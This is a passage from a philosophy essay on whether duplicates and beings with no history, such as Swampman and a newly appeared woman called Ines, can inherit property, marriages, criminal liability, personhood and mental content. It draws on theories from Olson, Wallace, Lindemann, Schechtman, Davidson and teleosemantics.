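The second row is hard to accept when the original and the copy both live. If a reliable scan is enough for continuity, then copying a woman's brain without altering it ends her existence, because she now has two continuers.

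### Can a society decide?

Sydney Shoemaker's imagined society seems to get by without settling any of this. *Personal identity and the radiation argument* (Olson, 2001) calls this society's members the Progressives and explains that high radiation would ruin their health, so they keep spare bodies with blank brains in lead vaults. The machine that carries out a body-change destroys the old brain. The recipient keeps the donor's property, spouse and offices, counts as the parent of the donor's children, and takes the blame for what the donor did.

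Shoemaker argued that the Progressives can't be wrong about surviving the procedure. They know all the physical facts, they don't believe in souls, and they seem to mean by "person" what we mean. So if they survive, we could too. He later gave up the idea that people could survive without their original brains, according to *Shoemaker's Problem of Too Many Thinkers*.

Olson replies by imagining a second society, the Conservatives, with the same machine and the same knowledge. They regard the procedure as a considerate form of suicide, since it leaves behind someone willing to look after the dead person's affairs. They say tearful goodbyes beforehand, and afterwards the recipient has a new name, no spouse and none of the donor's debts. By Shoemaker's reasoning the Conservatives must be right as well, and they too seem to mean the same thing by "person" as we do. The same procedure can't both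 preserve us and kill us, so Shoemaker's argument fails.

Olson is right that a custom can't make it true that somebody survived, but it can settle who gets the property. He mentions in passing that a country's Prime Minister may be a woman in one decade and a man in the next without anybody changing sex, because the office passes from one person to another. The Progressives could treat property and even marriage the same way. They would have good reason to, since the Conservatives' recipients remember only what they must regard as a stranger's life and tend to feel guilty about a stranger's misdeeds.

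Our own law lets an heir own a dead woman's house without being her or continuing her. He gets the house but not her past, so he doesn't become her widower or serve her sentence. This means the case isn't quite an exception to premise 3, but it does show that taking over someone's identity is only one way to get what they had. Every such custom still requires an earlier person whose place or property can be passed on. Neither society could use its rules to find Ines a house, because nobody left one for her.

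### A house, a marriage and a crime

Suppose Nadia owns a house worth £400,000, is married to Tom, and stole £30,000 from her employer. While she is unconscious, a machine scans her and builds a copy, and two women wake up in identical booths. Both remember buying the house, marrying Tom and stealing the money. Neither can tell from her own thoughts and memories whether she is the original.

The simplest rule gives everything to the original, as animalists and Nozick would probably recommend. Tom still has one wife and the house has one owner. The original goes to prison for four years and the copy goes free. But this rule works only if somebody kept track of the booths, and it leaves the copy with nothing on her first day. It also invites abuse. Schwitzgebel worries that Shriya-1, who loves science and hates housework, might make a duplicate to stay at home and be miserable. He thinks the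 duplicate needs the same rights to make contracts, move about and get medical care, but a duplicate with no money may find it hard to use the first two.

Dividing the claims works best for the house. The women can sell it and take £200,000 each, much as Schwitzgebel suggests for the two Shriyas' money. Dividing a marriage makes little sense, because Tom didn't promise anyone half his devotion and a court can't order him to split his love between two women. A prison sentence can be divided into two years each, but forty-eight copies would serve only a month each, and a thief who could afford enough copies could reduce each one's time to a few hours.

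Duplicating the claims gives each woman everything Nadia had. That can't work for the house unless somebody buys a second one, which neither Tom nor the taxpayer agreed to do. The marriage could be duplicated if all three want it, as Alaleh and the two Shriyas might. But Tom agreed to marry one woman, and it would be strange if a machine could give him a second wife without his consent.

If the sentence is duplicated, neither woman serves more than four years, though the total of eight looks excessive for one theft. Walker's view lends some support to punishing both, since both are tokens of the type that did it. An animalist could object that the copy is a new human being who has never stolen anything. Monton (2014), in *Morality Grounds Personal Identity*, thinks that facts about moral responsibility determine who is the same person as whom. Responsibility can link them indirectly, through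 a chain, so a woman of eighty may be the same person as a girl of three without being to blame for the gum the girl stole. On his approach, we have to ask directly whether Nadia's copy is to blame, and can't excuse her by first proving that she is somebody else. People who disagree about her identity will probably disagree about her blame too.

No single rule seems right for all three claims, because a house, a marriage and a conviction are such different things. The house can be sold and the money shared. The marriage should depend on what Tom and the two women now agree to. There is a case for holding both women liable for the crime, at least if Nadia had herself copied to escape punishment.

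In *You & Yours*, Cushing (2020) imagines a dispute like this before a judge. A rich man, Horace Dent, steps onto a platform in an abandoned alien spacecraft and presses some buttons. He vanishes, and a naked man with his memories appears behind a door. This man, B, is so delighted that he presses the buttons again, but this time he stays where he is and a second man, C, appears. Horace's younger brother, who stands to inherit, argues that B and C can't both be Horace, because they are two people, and that choosing one of them would be arbitrary. He concludes that neither is Horace and that Horace is dead.

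B answers that he existed alone between the first press and the second. Nobody would have doubted then that he was Horace, and he can't have stopped being Horace just because a machine copied him. This is a good reply to the argument based on there being two of them. But the brother's lawyer also argues that B doesn't share a single atom with the man who first stepped onto the platform, an objection that would apply even if B had left the machine alone. C appeals to memory, and asks why succeeding twice should count as failing. The lawyer compares their memories of Horace's passwords to money that a bank has paid into the wrong account, which doesn't belong to the account holder even though the mistake wasn't their fault.

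B shoots C in the car park, thinking that he would do better as the only claimant. The judge rules that neither man was Horace, but that each had been entitled to a third of the fortune, with the other third going to the brother. She thus separates property from identity, much as Olson's remark about the Prime Minister suggests. B had already argued that if he and C weren't Horace, they were at least his dependents or closest relatives. B then leaps onto the platform and presses the buttons. The man who appears asks for two-thirds of the money and says he is as innocent as a newborn, since by the judge's reasoning the murderer no longer exists.

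If he is too new to answer for B's crime, he is also too new to collect B's share. The same test applies to a gentler case in Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, in which Shriya, an artificial person, dies in a parachuting accident in August and technicians restore her from a backup made in March. Schwitzgebel lets the restored Shriya keep her possessions but is unsure whether she must keep a promise made in July or go to prison for a crime committed that month. She can point out that if the technicians had installed her in a second body in March, she wouldn't be responsible for what the first Shriya did in July, and the only difference is a delay. That is a strong argument, but if it succeeds, she should also lose anything she bought in July, at least if she claims it as the buyer. One of Schwitzgebel's readers adds that if restored people never had to answer for such crimes,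 someone who didn't mind losing a few months of memories could commit one and then be restored from the backup.

### What people believe about duplicates

Philosophers disagree about whether a replica is the traveller. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 40% accepted or leaned towards the view that a teleporter using new matter kills the traveller, and 35% towards the view that the traveller survives. About 44% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, and 19% a biological one. The psychological view had more support than survival did, perhaps because some philosophers think psychological continuity must have its normal cause.

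Philosophers worry more about the logic of branching than other people do. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested a rule that much of the philosophical debate assumes, that a person can be in only one place at a time. Across a series of studies, participants consistently judged that one person was in two places at once. This doesn't refute the logic, because "the same person" can also mean "exactly alike", and it is hard to be sure which sense people have in mind. But it suggests that a jury might be more willing than Cushing's judge to say that both men are Horace.

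Young children distinguish originals from copies. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) used a conjuring trick to persuade children that a machine could duplicate objects. The children were less willing to accept a copy of a blanket or toy they were attached to than a copy of a toy they merely liked. They also often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an exact duplicate. In a later study with Nathalia Gjersoe (2012), children of five and six watched the machine apparently copy a live hamster. They thought the second hamster shared more of the first one's physical features than its memories, and they were less willing to attribute the first hamster's memories to the second when the first had been named.

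People's judgments also depend on how the story is told. Most of the students and friends Walker asked would refuse to enter a teleporter. He then imagines scientists discovering that aliens have replaced our bodies every night to save us from lethal radiation. Walker expects that most of us would still believe we had lived for years, though the physical process is much the same. If he is right, some of the reluctance is fear of the unknown. All these studies and stories begin with an original, so they give no evidence about how people would judge Ines.

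### Why the theories don't help Ines

The theories of identity all have the same form:

a later person X is (or continues) an earlier person Y if and only if X stands in relation R to Y.

The theories differ over R, the relation that makes someone the same person as an earlier person Y. It may be a chain of memories, a living body or being the closest continuer. None of the theories gives a useful answer for Ines, because she has no predecessor to serve as Y. They agree only that she is not, and does not continue, anyone who lived before she appeared, which is all premise 4 requires. This doesn't settle whether a woman with no predecessor may hold rights, because the theories are about what makes people the same, not what people are owed.

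These views do apply to Ines from the second day. On Tuesday she has the same body as on Monday and remembers Monday's blackberries, so she is the same person on any of them. She keeps what she has acquired and still owes the farmer his coat.

Quasi-memory, which Shoemaker and Parfit designed to be less demanding than ordinary memory, doesn't help Ines either. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane, who has never been to Italy, now seems to remember lightning striking a Venetian bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul saw this happen and has kept the newspaper report, so Jane has learned something about his life. If Ines seems to remember a storm over a harbour, nobody had that experience, so nobody can confirm it. Even if weather records showed that there was such a storm, the match would be a coincidence.

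Ines might be Napoleon if a person is a soul and souls can move between bodies without carrying memories. Parfit thought that there could have been evidence for souls. For example, a Japanese woman might remember burying a bracelet as a Celtic warrior, and archaeologists might find it where she said, in ground undisturbed for two thousand years. If thousands of people made such predictions and they came true, we might have to take reincarnation seriously. But none of Ines's memories have been confirmed in this way. A soul that left no trace could equally have belonged to anyone, so a court would have no reason to give her Napoleon's property rather than someone else's.

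### Possible, fictional and composite predecessors

Ines might still look for a substitute, starting with a merely possible woman who would have had the childhood Ines remembers. But such a woman never bought anything, and too many possible women fit Ines's memories for her to single one out. One kept her grandmother's cottage, and another sold it the day before those memories break off.

Lewis thought that merely possible people are real and live in other worlds, as concrete as ours but causally cut off from it. Even if he was right, the possible woman's cottage is in her world, and nothing she did could have caused Ines's memories. If matching a possible owner were enough to give someone a claim to a house, you could claim any house in Leeds, because for each one there is a possible person who bought it and whose mind was just like yours.

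Having a fictional character's memories wouldn't give Ines a claim to the character's money either, even though someone wrote the book. Suppose her memories match the life of Jane Eyre, who inherits £20,000 from an uncle in Madeira and shares it with her three cousins. Ines sincerely believes that £5,000 of it is hers, but no bank has the money, because no uncle ever deposited it. Some philosophers hold that fictional characters exist as abstract things created by their authors, so Charlotte Brontë did create something. But that abstract thing doesn't have £5,000 either, because Jane has the money only in the novel. If somebody had built Ines from the text of a recent novel, the novelist might have a copyright complaint against the builder, but that would give Ines nothing.

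A mind assembled from fragments of many people is different, because the donors are real people with real houses. A woman made this way also differs from Ines, who copies nobody even in part. If a thousand donors each supplied an equal share of her memories and character, none would be strongly connected to her in Parfit's sense, though she might seem to have a thousand predecessors. Parfit's threshold is half the usual number of connections, and each donor would supply a tenth of one per cent. Even three equal donors would fall short. Two would each just reach the threshold, but she couldn't be identical with both because they are two people. If one donor supplied nearly everything, she might continue that donor, as Jane would come close to continuing Paul if the surgeons had copied almost all of his mind into her.

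Since Parfit thought that connectedness matters and comes in degrees, someone might propose that claims should pass in proportion to it. If each of a thousand donors had a house worth £300,000, the composite woman would get £300 from each, or £300,000 in total, and would start life as rich as the average donor. If one of them had earned a ten-year prison sentence, she would have to serve just under four days of it. It is hard to see how a marriage could be divided this way. The proposal is even less attractive if the donors are alive, since they still need their houses and don't give away property by letting a machine copy their memories.

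A woman put together from fragments of several people is more like their child than a continuation of any of them. Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya and Alaleh making an infant whose initial settings blend their own, with some random variation. Nobody would think that the infant takes over their marriage or their debts. It can expect care from them because they made it, and it may inherit from them when they die. A composite adult might have similar claims on people who agreed to take part in making her. If somebody took the fragments without the donors' knowledge, the person who put her together would owe her something, rather than the donors.

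## Identity as a network of relations

According to the theories above, identity depends on a mind, a brain or a living body. Kathleen Wallace thinks this leaves out too much of what a person is. Her question about the broken teleporter suggests that memories and bodies don't settle who is now a spouse, a parent or a citizen. In her view, being a parent or a citizen helps to make someone the particular self they are, so replying that a society can decide the matter by custom, as Shoemaker's Progressives do, underrates these relations.

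If she is right, Swampman may be better off than the earlier theories suggested, because he takes over all of Davidson's relations at once, while Ines has no existing relations to take over.

### The cumulative network model

Wallace explains her model with an imaginary woman called Lindsey, who is a mother, a novelist, an English speaker, an Irish Catholic, a feminist and a philosophy professor. She is also short-sighted, left-handed and afraid of heights. Wallace calls these "traits", and each relates Lindsey to something. Being a mother relates her to a child. Speaking English depends on her brain and voice, but also on a grammar and other speakers. The traits also affect one another. If Lindsey carries the gene for Huntington's disease, that is a fact about her cells, but it also concerns her relatives and may lead her to join a support group for carriers. Wallace claims that Lindsey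 is the whole network of these traits, and that her body is a smaller network within it. Her child isn't part of her, though being that child's mother is part of what makes her Lindsey.

Any of these traits can change, and Wallace doubts that any single one has to stay. Lindsey persists as long as a *sufficient cluster* of them does. The idea comes from the philosophy of biology, where Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties, none of which every member must have. A man who becomes quadriplegic still has his mind and his family. A woman with advanced dementia has lost most of her memories, but she has the same body and is still somebody's wife and mother, and the people around her help to sustain her as a self. Robinson Crusoe remains himself after losing his social life, much as an amputee does after losing a leg. A severed leg, however, doesn't have enough of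 a person's traits to be that person. Wallace gives no rule for how many traits are enough, and she isn't sure that there is a clear threshold short of death.

The network is also *cumulative*, because a self's past is part of the self. Wallace compares a self to a game of chess, in which the position after twenty moves results from those moves and limits what the players can do next. In the same way, Lindsey at thirty-five is the result of her life so far. Someone who renounces a religion is still a person who once professed it, and couldn't regret having done so if that past no longer belonged to them.

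The rules of chess support this comparison better than Wallace's description does. Two boards can look identical and still allow different moves, because a player may castle only if the king and rook have never moved. So the past can affect what is permitted now even if nothing on the board records it. Similarly, Nadia and her copy may match in every detail even though only one of them signed a mortgage.

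Wallace also uses the model to separate the question of whether we are blaming the right person from the question of what we may fairly do to them. A man who embezzled money ten years ago and now has dementia is still the man who took it, whether or not he remembers. It may be wrong to punish him in his present condition, but we can say so without claiming that he is a different person.

### One replacement or two

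If a teleporter malfunctions and two people emerge, Wallace thinks that the traveller has ceased to exist and two new selves have begun. She takes a similar view of fusion, in which surgeons put one person's brain into another's body. The result is a new self connected to two histories, neither of which is its own. But she thinks that a self continues when a single replacement takes its place, even with an entirely new body, and she counts Swampman as an example. Nearly all the theories considered so far imply instead that he is somebody new.

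Wallace treats branching differently mainly because a machine that copies bodies doesn't copy social relations, so the network can't spread over two people. Here is one reconstruction of her argument, in steps that are not her own.

1. A self is a whole network, including its ties to particular people.
2. Many of those ties have room for only one person at each end.
3. A lone replacement can take up all of them together, while everyone else carries on as before.
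4. Two replacements would have to share the ties or divide them. If they share a marriage, it becomes a marriage of three. If they divide the ties, each gets only part of the network.
5. So a lone replacement can continue the network, and neither of two can.

The argument works best when two new bodies appear at once and both go home to the same husband, but it works badly when the original lives on. Suppose a man steps out of the booth in his old body and his wife is waiting outside, while the copy is on Mars, where nobody knows about it. The machine hasn't duplicated his marriage, which is a good reason to deny that the copy is the traveller but no reason to deny that the man outside the booth is. Like the wide psychological view, Wallace's verdict therefore has the awkward result that being copied ends a person's existence.

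Marya Schechtman, who defends a related theory, also thinks that branching breaks up a person. On her view, a person is a single focus for everything we care about in dealing with them, and branching divides those concerns between two people. Raymond Martin, reviewing her book *Staying Alive* (2014), points out that if nobody knew about the split and the two never met, it might not disrupt anyone's concerns. He expects her to answer that the object of those concerns would still have lost its unity. But if unity can be lost without affecting how anyone deals with the person, it isn't the practical unity that the theory started with. A defender of network identity would do better to say that the original continues and the copy is new, and that the self ends only when neither candidate has a better claim.

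### Is Swampman married?

If Swampman continues Davidson, premise 4 of the inheritance argument is false in his case. He already owns Davidson's house and may vote in the next American election, without needing a court to grant him either right. He also owes the rest of any mortgage and is liable if Davidson cheated on his taxes.

The marriage is a good test of this because a marriage begins with two people agreeing to it, and Swampman never agreed to anything, though Davidson's wife may believe he did. Wallace's own objection to psychological theories is that being a spouse is not merely a state of mind. In a later essay for *Aeon*, Wallace writes that the relations themselves matter to who a self is, as well as the memory or consciousness of them. If Swampman's belief that he is her husband doesn't make him her husband, it is hard to see why her belief should.

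In 1556 Arnaud du Tilh arrived in the French village of Artigat and passed himself off as Martin Guerre, who had left his wife eight years earlier. Arnaud lived with her for about three years and they had children. Then the real Martin came back, and Arnaud was exposed and hanged. He failed because Martin was alive, but suppose Martin had died in the wars and nobody had ever found Arnaud out. Arnaud would have been the only candidate for being Martin and would have kept Martin's place in the village for life, but most people would still say that he had deceived Martin's widow.

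A defender of Wallace can answer that Arnaud had a different body and a past of his own, whereas Swampman is exactly like Davidson and isn't lying. That difference is important, but only some of Davidson's traits can count toward the sufficient cluster. Swampman has Davidson's height and command of English whatever we decide about his identity. He is a husband and a son, and wrote Davidson's articles, only if he is Davidson, so we can't use those traits as evidence that he is. The case for identity therefore rests almost entirely on likeness of body and mind, even though the model was meant to improve on theories that look only at bodies and minds.

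Wallace's account of fusion weakens Swampman's claim to Davidson's history. She says that a fused self can't claim either of the two earlier histories, partly because it didn't exist to experience them as its own. Swampman didn't exist during Davidson's life either. Wallace could reply that fusion mixes two networks, while Swampman keeps Davidson's intact, but then she would have to give up her point about experience.

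Another defence is that some relations consist entirely in other people's acceptance. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human ('Mind Uploading')*, argue that personal identity is largely a social construct. They distinguish two senses of the phrase. A wristwatch is socially constructed in the *causal* sense, because people made it. Being a prime minister is socially constructed in the *constitutive* sense, because we can't explain what it is without mentioning social facts. They defend their claim by comparing a person moved to a machine with the Dalai Lama, whom Tibetan Buddhists recognise as the reincarnation of the previous one. One author thinks that there are only beliefs about who someone is and no further truth, while the other suspects that this leaves something out.

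The second of them seems right, because communities can disagree. Since 1995 there have been two rival Panchen Lamas, one recognised by the Dalai Lama and the other installed by the Chinese government. Being accepted by the right people may be all it takes to hold a religious office, but it is harder to believe that whether a man has lived before depends on which country he is in. If acceptance were enough, Swampman would be Davidson in Berkeley, where his friends take him for Davidson, and somebody else in a town where everyone had seen a film of the lightning creating him.

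Swampman could still become married in his own right. Until 2006, Scots law could treat a couple as married if they had lived together as husband and wife for long enough and people generally believed they were married. Under a rule like that, he might become the husband of Davidson's wife after living with her for some years, even though he isn't the man she first married. Davidson was a citizen because he was born in Massachusetts. Swampman wasn't born anywhere, but a legislature could still make him a citizen. Like an heir, he would then take over Davidson's position without having lived Davidson's life.

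Wallace wouldn't want to separate practice and metaphysics so sharply. In *The Network Self* (2019), she argues that practical concerns can help decide cases of fission and fusion, and that practice and metaphysics may each have to give way to the other. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it makes the verdict on Swampman less useful as evidence. If we count him as Davidson partly because that would be easiest for his wife and his bank, we can't then tell the bank it has to deal with him because he is Davidson.

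In *Reply to Meyers, Cahoone, Colapietro, and Pratt*, Wallace (2020) responds to four philosophers' comments on the book, on subjects from self-deception to social power. Her general strategy is to avoid choosing between minds and animals. She instead calls selves *natural complexes*, a term from the American philosopher Justus Buchler, hoping to avoid too narrow a picture of what we are. This may help with Cahoone's topic, the identity and integrity of a self, since a complex can have many constituents and still be one thing. It doesn't help much with Swampman, because a complex must also have some condition for lasting, and we would still need to know whether a coincidental duplicate meets it.

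### Ines on her first morning

Swampman could take the place of a man who had died, but when Ines appears in her field, nobody has gone missing and no family is waiting for her. Premise 4 is therefore as true of her on Wallace's model as on any other. But the model doesn't imply that she isn't a self. Wallace thinks that people who result from fission and fusion start new histories of their own, and they start them as adults.

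Ines may even have a small network from the first moment. She has no past at nine o'clock, but nothing has a past when it begins. She already has a working human body, some fears and the ability to speak English. Some of her traits relate her to other people. Any English speaker within earshot could understand her, everyone has a duty not to hit her, and she is probably trespassing. Her network is thin, like a baby's. At the age of one, Lindsey lived in New Jersey and was somebody's daughter, but she wasn't yet a novelist, a feminist or anyone's wife.

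The trouble with this repair is that too many things have a network of relations. A scarecrow in the same field has relations to the farmer and the crows. Ines's network is the network of a self because she can think and feel. So if her network gives her a claim on anyone, it seems to do so because of that ability, which is only one part of the network and which she would have even if she were related to nobody.

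A composed chess problem resembles Ines because it is a position that someone has set up without playing a game. Whether White may castle depends on earlier moves, and there weren't any. Solvers therefore follow a convention that allows castling unless someone can prove that the king or rook must have moved. Capturing *en passant* is legal only just after a pawn has advanced two squares, and the convention forbids it unless someone can prove that the pawn has just done so. The pieces have legal moves even though they have no history, and people chose different presumptions for different moves. Officials could similarly presume that Ines is an adult, but not that she has earned a pension.

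Ines's view of herself is harder to sort out. Wallace thinks we reflect from several perspectives at once. When Lindsey wonders whether to have another child, she considers it as a mother, a wife and a philosopher with work to do. If someone offers Ines a job abroad, she may hesitate as a daughter who doesn't want to leave her mother alone. Her reluctance is real, even though she is nobody's daughter and, by Wallace's standards, remembering a mother doesn't make her a daughter.

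### Being held by other people

Perhaps other people could give Ines a fuller network by treating her as somebody. In *What Child Is This?*, Hilde Lindemann describes how her family did this for her sister Carla, who had hydrocephaly, a build-up of fluid in the brain, and died at eighteen months. Carla couldn't lift her head or grasp anything, and she probably had no idea of who she was. Their mother saw her above all as a very sick baby, but Hilde, who was six, saw her as a playmate. One afternoon Hilde carried her down a dark staircase to join their mother and a visitor. Their mother went stiff with fright, then praised Hilde for being a good big sister.

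Lindemann calls this *holding* someone in personhood. It has four parts. A person has mental states, her body expresses them, other people recognise what it expresses, and they respond. Part of recognising her is telling stories about who she is, and Carla's family had to tell all of hers. Holding doesn't always take that much effort. A stranger in a shop doorway who smiles and says it's getting colder is doing it too. By this standard, the farmer holds Ines in personhood as soon as he asks whether she is all right.

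The stories have to fit the facts. Carla's neurologist couldn't have made her a member of the family down the street by describing her as one, and the farmer can't make Ines a missing heiress. Ines's own stories about her childhood don't fit the facts either. Lindemann thinks caring for people sometimes means giving up a story about them, so Ines's friends may eventually have to help her give up her stories about the grandmother and the ring. In the meantime, they could let her talk about her childhood, as long as nobody relies on what she says in court.

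Having nobody who knows you is also a practical disadvantage. Lindemann imagines a white policeman who takes a black teenager for a thief because he is driving a BMW. The car belongs to his mother, who can come to the police station and correct the officer. Ines has nobody who could do this for her if a policeman took her for a burglar.

Lindemann sets limits on who can be held, and one of them looks like a problem for Ines. The family cat could do far more than Carla, and the family loved him too, but Lindemann thinks he couldn't be a person because cats don't share our form of life. Carla did, because she had a human body and was born into a web of human relationships as a daughter, sister and grandchild. Ines has only the body. Lindemann also thinks that even strangers owed it to Carla to see her as "some mother's child", a phrase she takes from Eva Kittay, and Ines is no mother's child.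 But it would be perverse to hold this against Ines, because the phrase is about how to treat a person, and a doctor can treat a patient that way without checking that the patient has a mother.

Schechtman turns similar materials into a theory of what persons are. To be a person, she argues in *Staying Alive*, is to live a *person life*, which has three main components:

- the individual's physical and mental capacities
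- everyday activities and dealings with other people
- the institutions and customs that make those dealings possible, such as schools, laws and the registration of births

These institutions define what she calls *person-space*, and someone becomes a person by getting a place in it. As in Wallace's model, the components form a cluster and none is strictly necessary. Ines has the first from the start and could have the second within hours. The third already exists around her, but it has no record of her. A typical person life also begins with years of dependence on others, which Ines never had. The theory can include a baby who dies before growing up, so it should also be able to include an adult who was never a baby.

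How soon Ines counts as a person depends on what a community asks of her. *Who Gets a Place in Person-Space?* (2018) compares Schechtman with the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, for whom the community "defines the person as person". Schechtman appeals to the role of other people to count infants and people with severe mental disabilities as persons. Menkiti thought that people become persons gradually, by taking part in communal life and meeting its obligations. Ines might therefore be a person within hours on Schechtman's view but need several years on Menkiti's.

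Letting a place in person-space decide who exists creates a difficulty. Schechtman counts patients in a permanent vegetative state as persons, partly because their families still visit them, call them by name and play them music. Bělohrad (2014) replies in *On Schechtman's Person Life View* that families treat the dead in much the same way. They wash and dress a dead mother, visit her grave and tell a son that mum wouldn't have wanted him to drop out of university. The mother still has a place in person-space, but she no longer exists. Ines is the reverse case, since at nine o'clock she exists but nobody has yet given her a place. The two cases suggest that having a place and being someone are different things, though they usually go together.

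### Can recognition justify itself?

Suppose the farmer walks over and treats Ines as a person, and someone asks him why. If he answers that she is one, then she was a person before he got there, so he didn't make her one. If she is a person only because people like him treat her as one, he had no more reason to greet her than to greet the scarecrow, and walking past wouldn't have been a mistake. Recognition can't give Ines her standing if her standing is the reason for recognising her, which is known as the circularity objection.

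Arto Laitinen discusses a moral version of the problem. If someone's moral status depends on how others happen to respond, it isn't unconditional in the way we think it should be. Bělohrad finds a related fault in Schechtman's treatment of brain transplants. Schechtman thinks that when surgeons move a brain and keep the old body alive, who is who depends partly on how people would treat the two afterwards. A patient who asks whether to fear the pain after such an operation would have to be told that it depends on what other people will think. That answer wouldn't help the patient, and telling Ines that she has rights if the village decides she does wouldn't help her either.

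History gives the objection more weight, because whole societies have refused to recognise people. Schechtman argues that slavery in the American South did not deprive enslaved people of personhood. Oyowe, in *Social Persons, Social Inequality and Social Death*, rejects her argument and holds that such oppression can involve a literal kind of death in the social world. If he is right, the slaveholders destroyed something real, which helps to explain how terrible the wrong was. But it can't be the whole explanation. Ines has no social life to lose on her first morning, yet people would still wrong her if they locked her in a barn from the start and never spoke to her.

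One solution is to base Ines's status on her *capacity* to form a network. She could make friends and promises even before the farmer saw her. Laitinen notes that a view which bases status on individuals' capacities alone clearly passes the moral test. But it is no longer a network view, because Ines would have the same capacities if she were the only person on earth. It also leaves out Carla, who failed the philosophers' criteria for being a person that Lindemann goes through, such as rational reflection, self-awareness and speech. Ines seems to meet them all within a minute of appearing. Since Carla had a family but almost no capacities, and Ines is the reverse, an account that rests on only one of these will exclude one of them.

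Lindemann has a better reply, which is that when we recognise someone, we respond to something already there and can get it right or wrong. A grimace may express embarrassment or only indigestion, and an observer can mistake one for the other. Carla felt things, could fix her attention and could be comforted, and her family responded to that. Lindemann also thinks that everyone has a duty to hold in personhood anyone who *could* be held. So the farmer should respond to Ines because she is frightened and her face shows it, which was true before he looked up. His response then gives her things she didn't have, such as a place in the village and people who know her name. This is no more circular than feeding a hungry child, where the food makes the child grow but the hunger was the reason for providing it.

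This answers the objection but somewhat weakens network identity, because the duty to treat Ines as a person now rests first on her mental states and the body that expresses them, and only afterwards on her relations. Her relations still matter a great deal, since a human life without any would be very poor. Lindemann mentions Kaspar Hauser, the German boy said to have grown up in a dark cell, as a warning of what happens to people whom nobody holds. But nobody may ignore Ines because she lacks a network on her first morning, and that lack is a reason to help her build one.

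The reply also assumes that Ines is frightened, not just that her face looks frightened. Anyone who thinks a mind needs a history will deny that she is, and will say the farmer is making the mistake Lindemann warned about by reading an expression into a face with no mind behind it.

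## Whether a being without a history has thoughts and interests

When Ines asks the farmer where she is, he assumes that she wants to know. He is wrong if a being without a history has no mind, and the argument that such a being therefore has no rights runs as follows:

1. A being has rights only if it has beliefs, desires or plans.
2. Beliefs, desires and plans must have content, which means that they must be about something.
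3. Nothing has content without a history of the right kind.
4. Ines has no history when she appears.

So Ines has no rights when she appears.

Premise 1 has some appeal whether rights depend on choice or on interests, since it is hard to see how anyone could choose without wanting something, and many of our interests come from what we want. Premise 2 is hard to deny, since anyone who wants must want something. Premise 3 is surprising because most people assume what you are thinking depends only on what happens inside you.

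### Twin Earth and Davidson's verdict

In 1975 Hilary Putnam challenged this assumption with a story about a planet called Twin Earth. It matches Earth in every detail, down to a duplicate of each inhabitant, except that its lakes contain XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H2O. The story is set in 1750, when nobody on either planet knows what the liquid is made of. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, both say "Water is wet". Putnam argued that Oscar's word refers to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, the only such liquid he has ever come across. Since the two men are the same inside, something outside them must determine what their words refer to.

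Other philosophers extended the point from words to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, while Twin Oscar has never had a thought about water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that the two men can't be exact duplicates, because human bodies are mostly water. Putnam had other examples without this flaw, including one that swaps aluminium and molybdenum.

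Tyler Burge argued that content also depends on other people. A man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. If the people around him had used the word for a wider range of ailments, he could have been in the same internal state and had a different belief, which might have been true.

These examples support the existence of wide content, but they don't establish premise 3, because they concern people with different histories and Ines has no history. Jackman argues in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* that having no causal history isn't the same as having a causal history with nothing. Twin Oscar's years of drinking XYZ prevent his word "water" from referring to H2O, but nothing in Ines's life prevents hers from doing so.

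Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean "house" by the sound "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything or have any thoughts. He was right about recognition, since nobody can recognise a person they are meeting for the first time. But this doesn't show that Swampman has no thoughts, because a man who doesn't recognise his visitors can still wonder who they are.

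Davidson based the larger claim on a view about how words connect to things. If the sight of the moon, and nothing else, causes someone to accept a certain sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". People can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but Davidson held that all thought and language must rest on some direct historical links of this kind.

Ines can form such a link almost at once. Suppose the moon is still up at nine o'clock and she remarks on it to the farmer. The moon caused her remark, and she would say the same on similar mornings but not if the moon weren't visible. An interpreter who followed her for a week would find her no harder to understand than any other English speaker. Davidson allowed, in a footnote, that an accidentally created being could come to think, and would only need time to acquire a causal history.

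### Thoughts and natural selection

Function-based theories of content require a longer history. They try to explain how thoughts can be mistaken, and to do this they have to distinguish what a mental state is supposed to respond to from what it happens to respond to. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her mental state were about whatever causes it, it would be about cats or small foxes, and she wouldn't have made a mistake.

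Biologists already make this kind of distinction. A failing heart is still supposed to pump blood. On the usual account, this is because earlier hearts helped their owners to survive and reproduce by pumping blood, so natural selection favoured them. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander apply the same idea to the mind. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, describes a simple system in which one part produces a state R and another part responds with behaviour B. Then:

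R has content C if and only if C is the condition under which B fulfils its biological function.

A signal from a frog's eye makes the frog shoot out its tongue in a certain direction. The tongue does its job when an insect is in that direction, so the signal represents an insect there. If a boy flicks a pellet past and the frog snaps at it, the frog has made a mistake.

If functions come from ancestors, Ines's organs have no functions. Her heart isn't supposed to pump blood, and her brain isn't supposed to keep track of anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) describes a man having a heart attack just as an exact duplicate of him forms, also clutching its chest. On the ancestry view, something is wrong only with the man, though a doctor who accepted this would still have good reason to treat them both.

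Learning may not give Ines thoughts either. According to Lalor, Millikan and Neander think that learning depends on inherited mechanisms that already have functions, so Swampman could only "replica-learn" and acquire "replica-beliefs". If so, Ines could live to ninety, run a hospital and bring up four children without ever having a thought. Her children presumably would have thoughts, because they would have ancestors through their father. Other function-based theories are less strict. Justin Garson counts a brain's keeping some connections and losing others as selection, so Ines's brain could acquire functions of its own as she gains experience.

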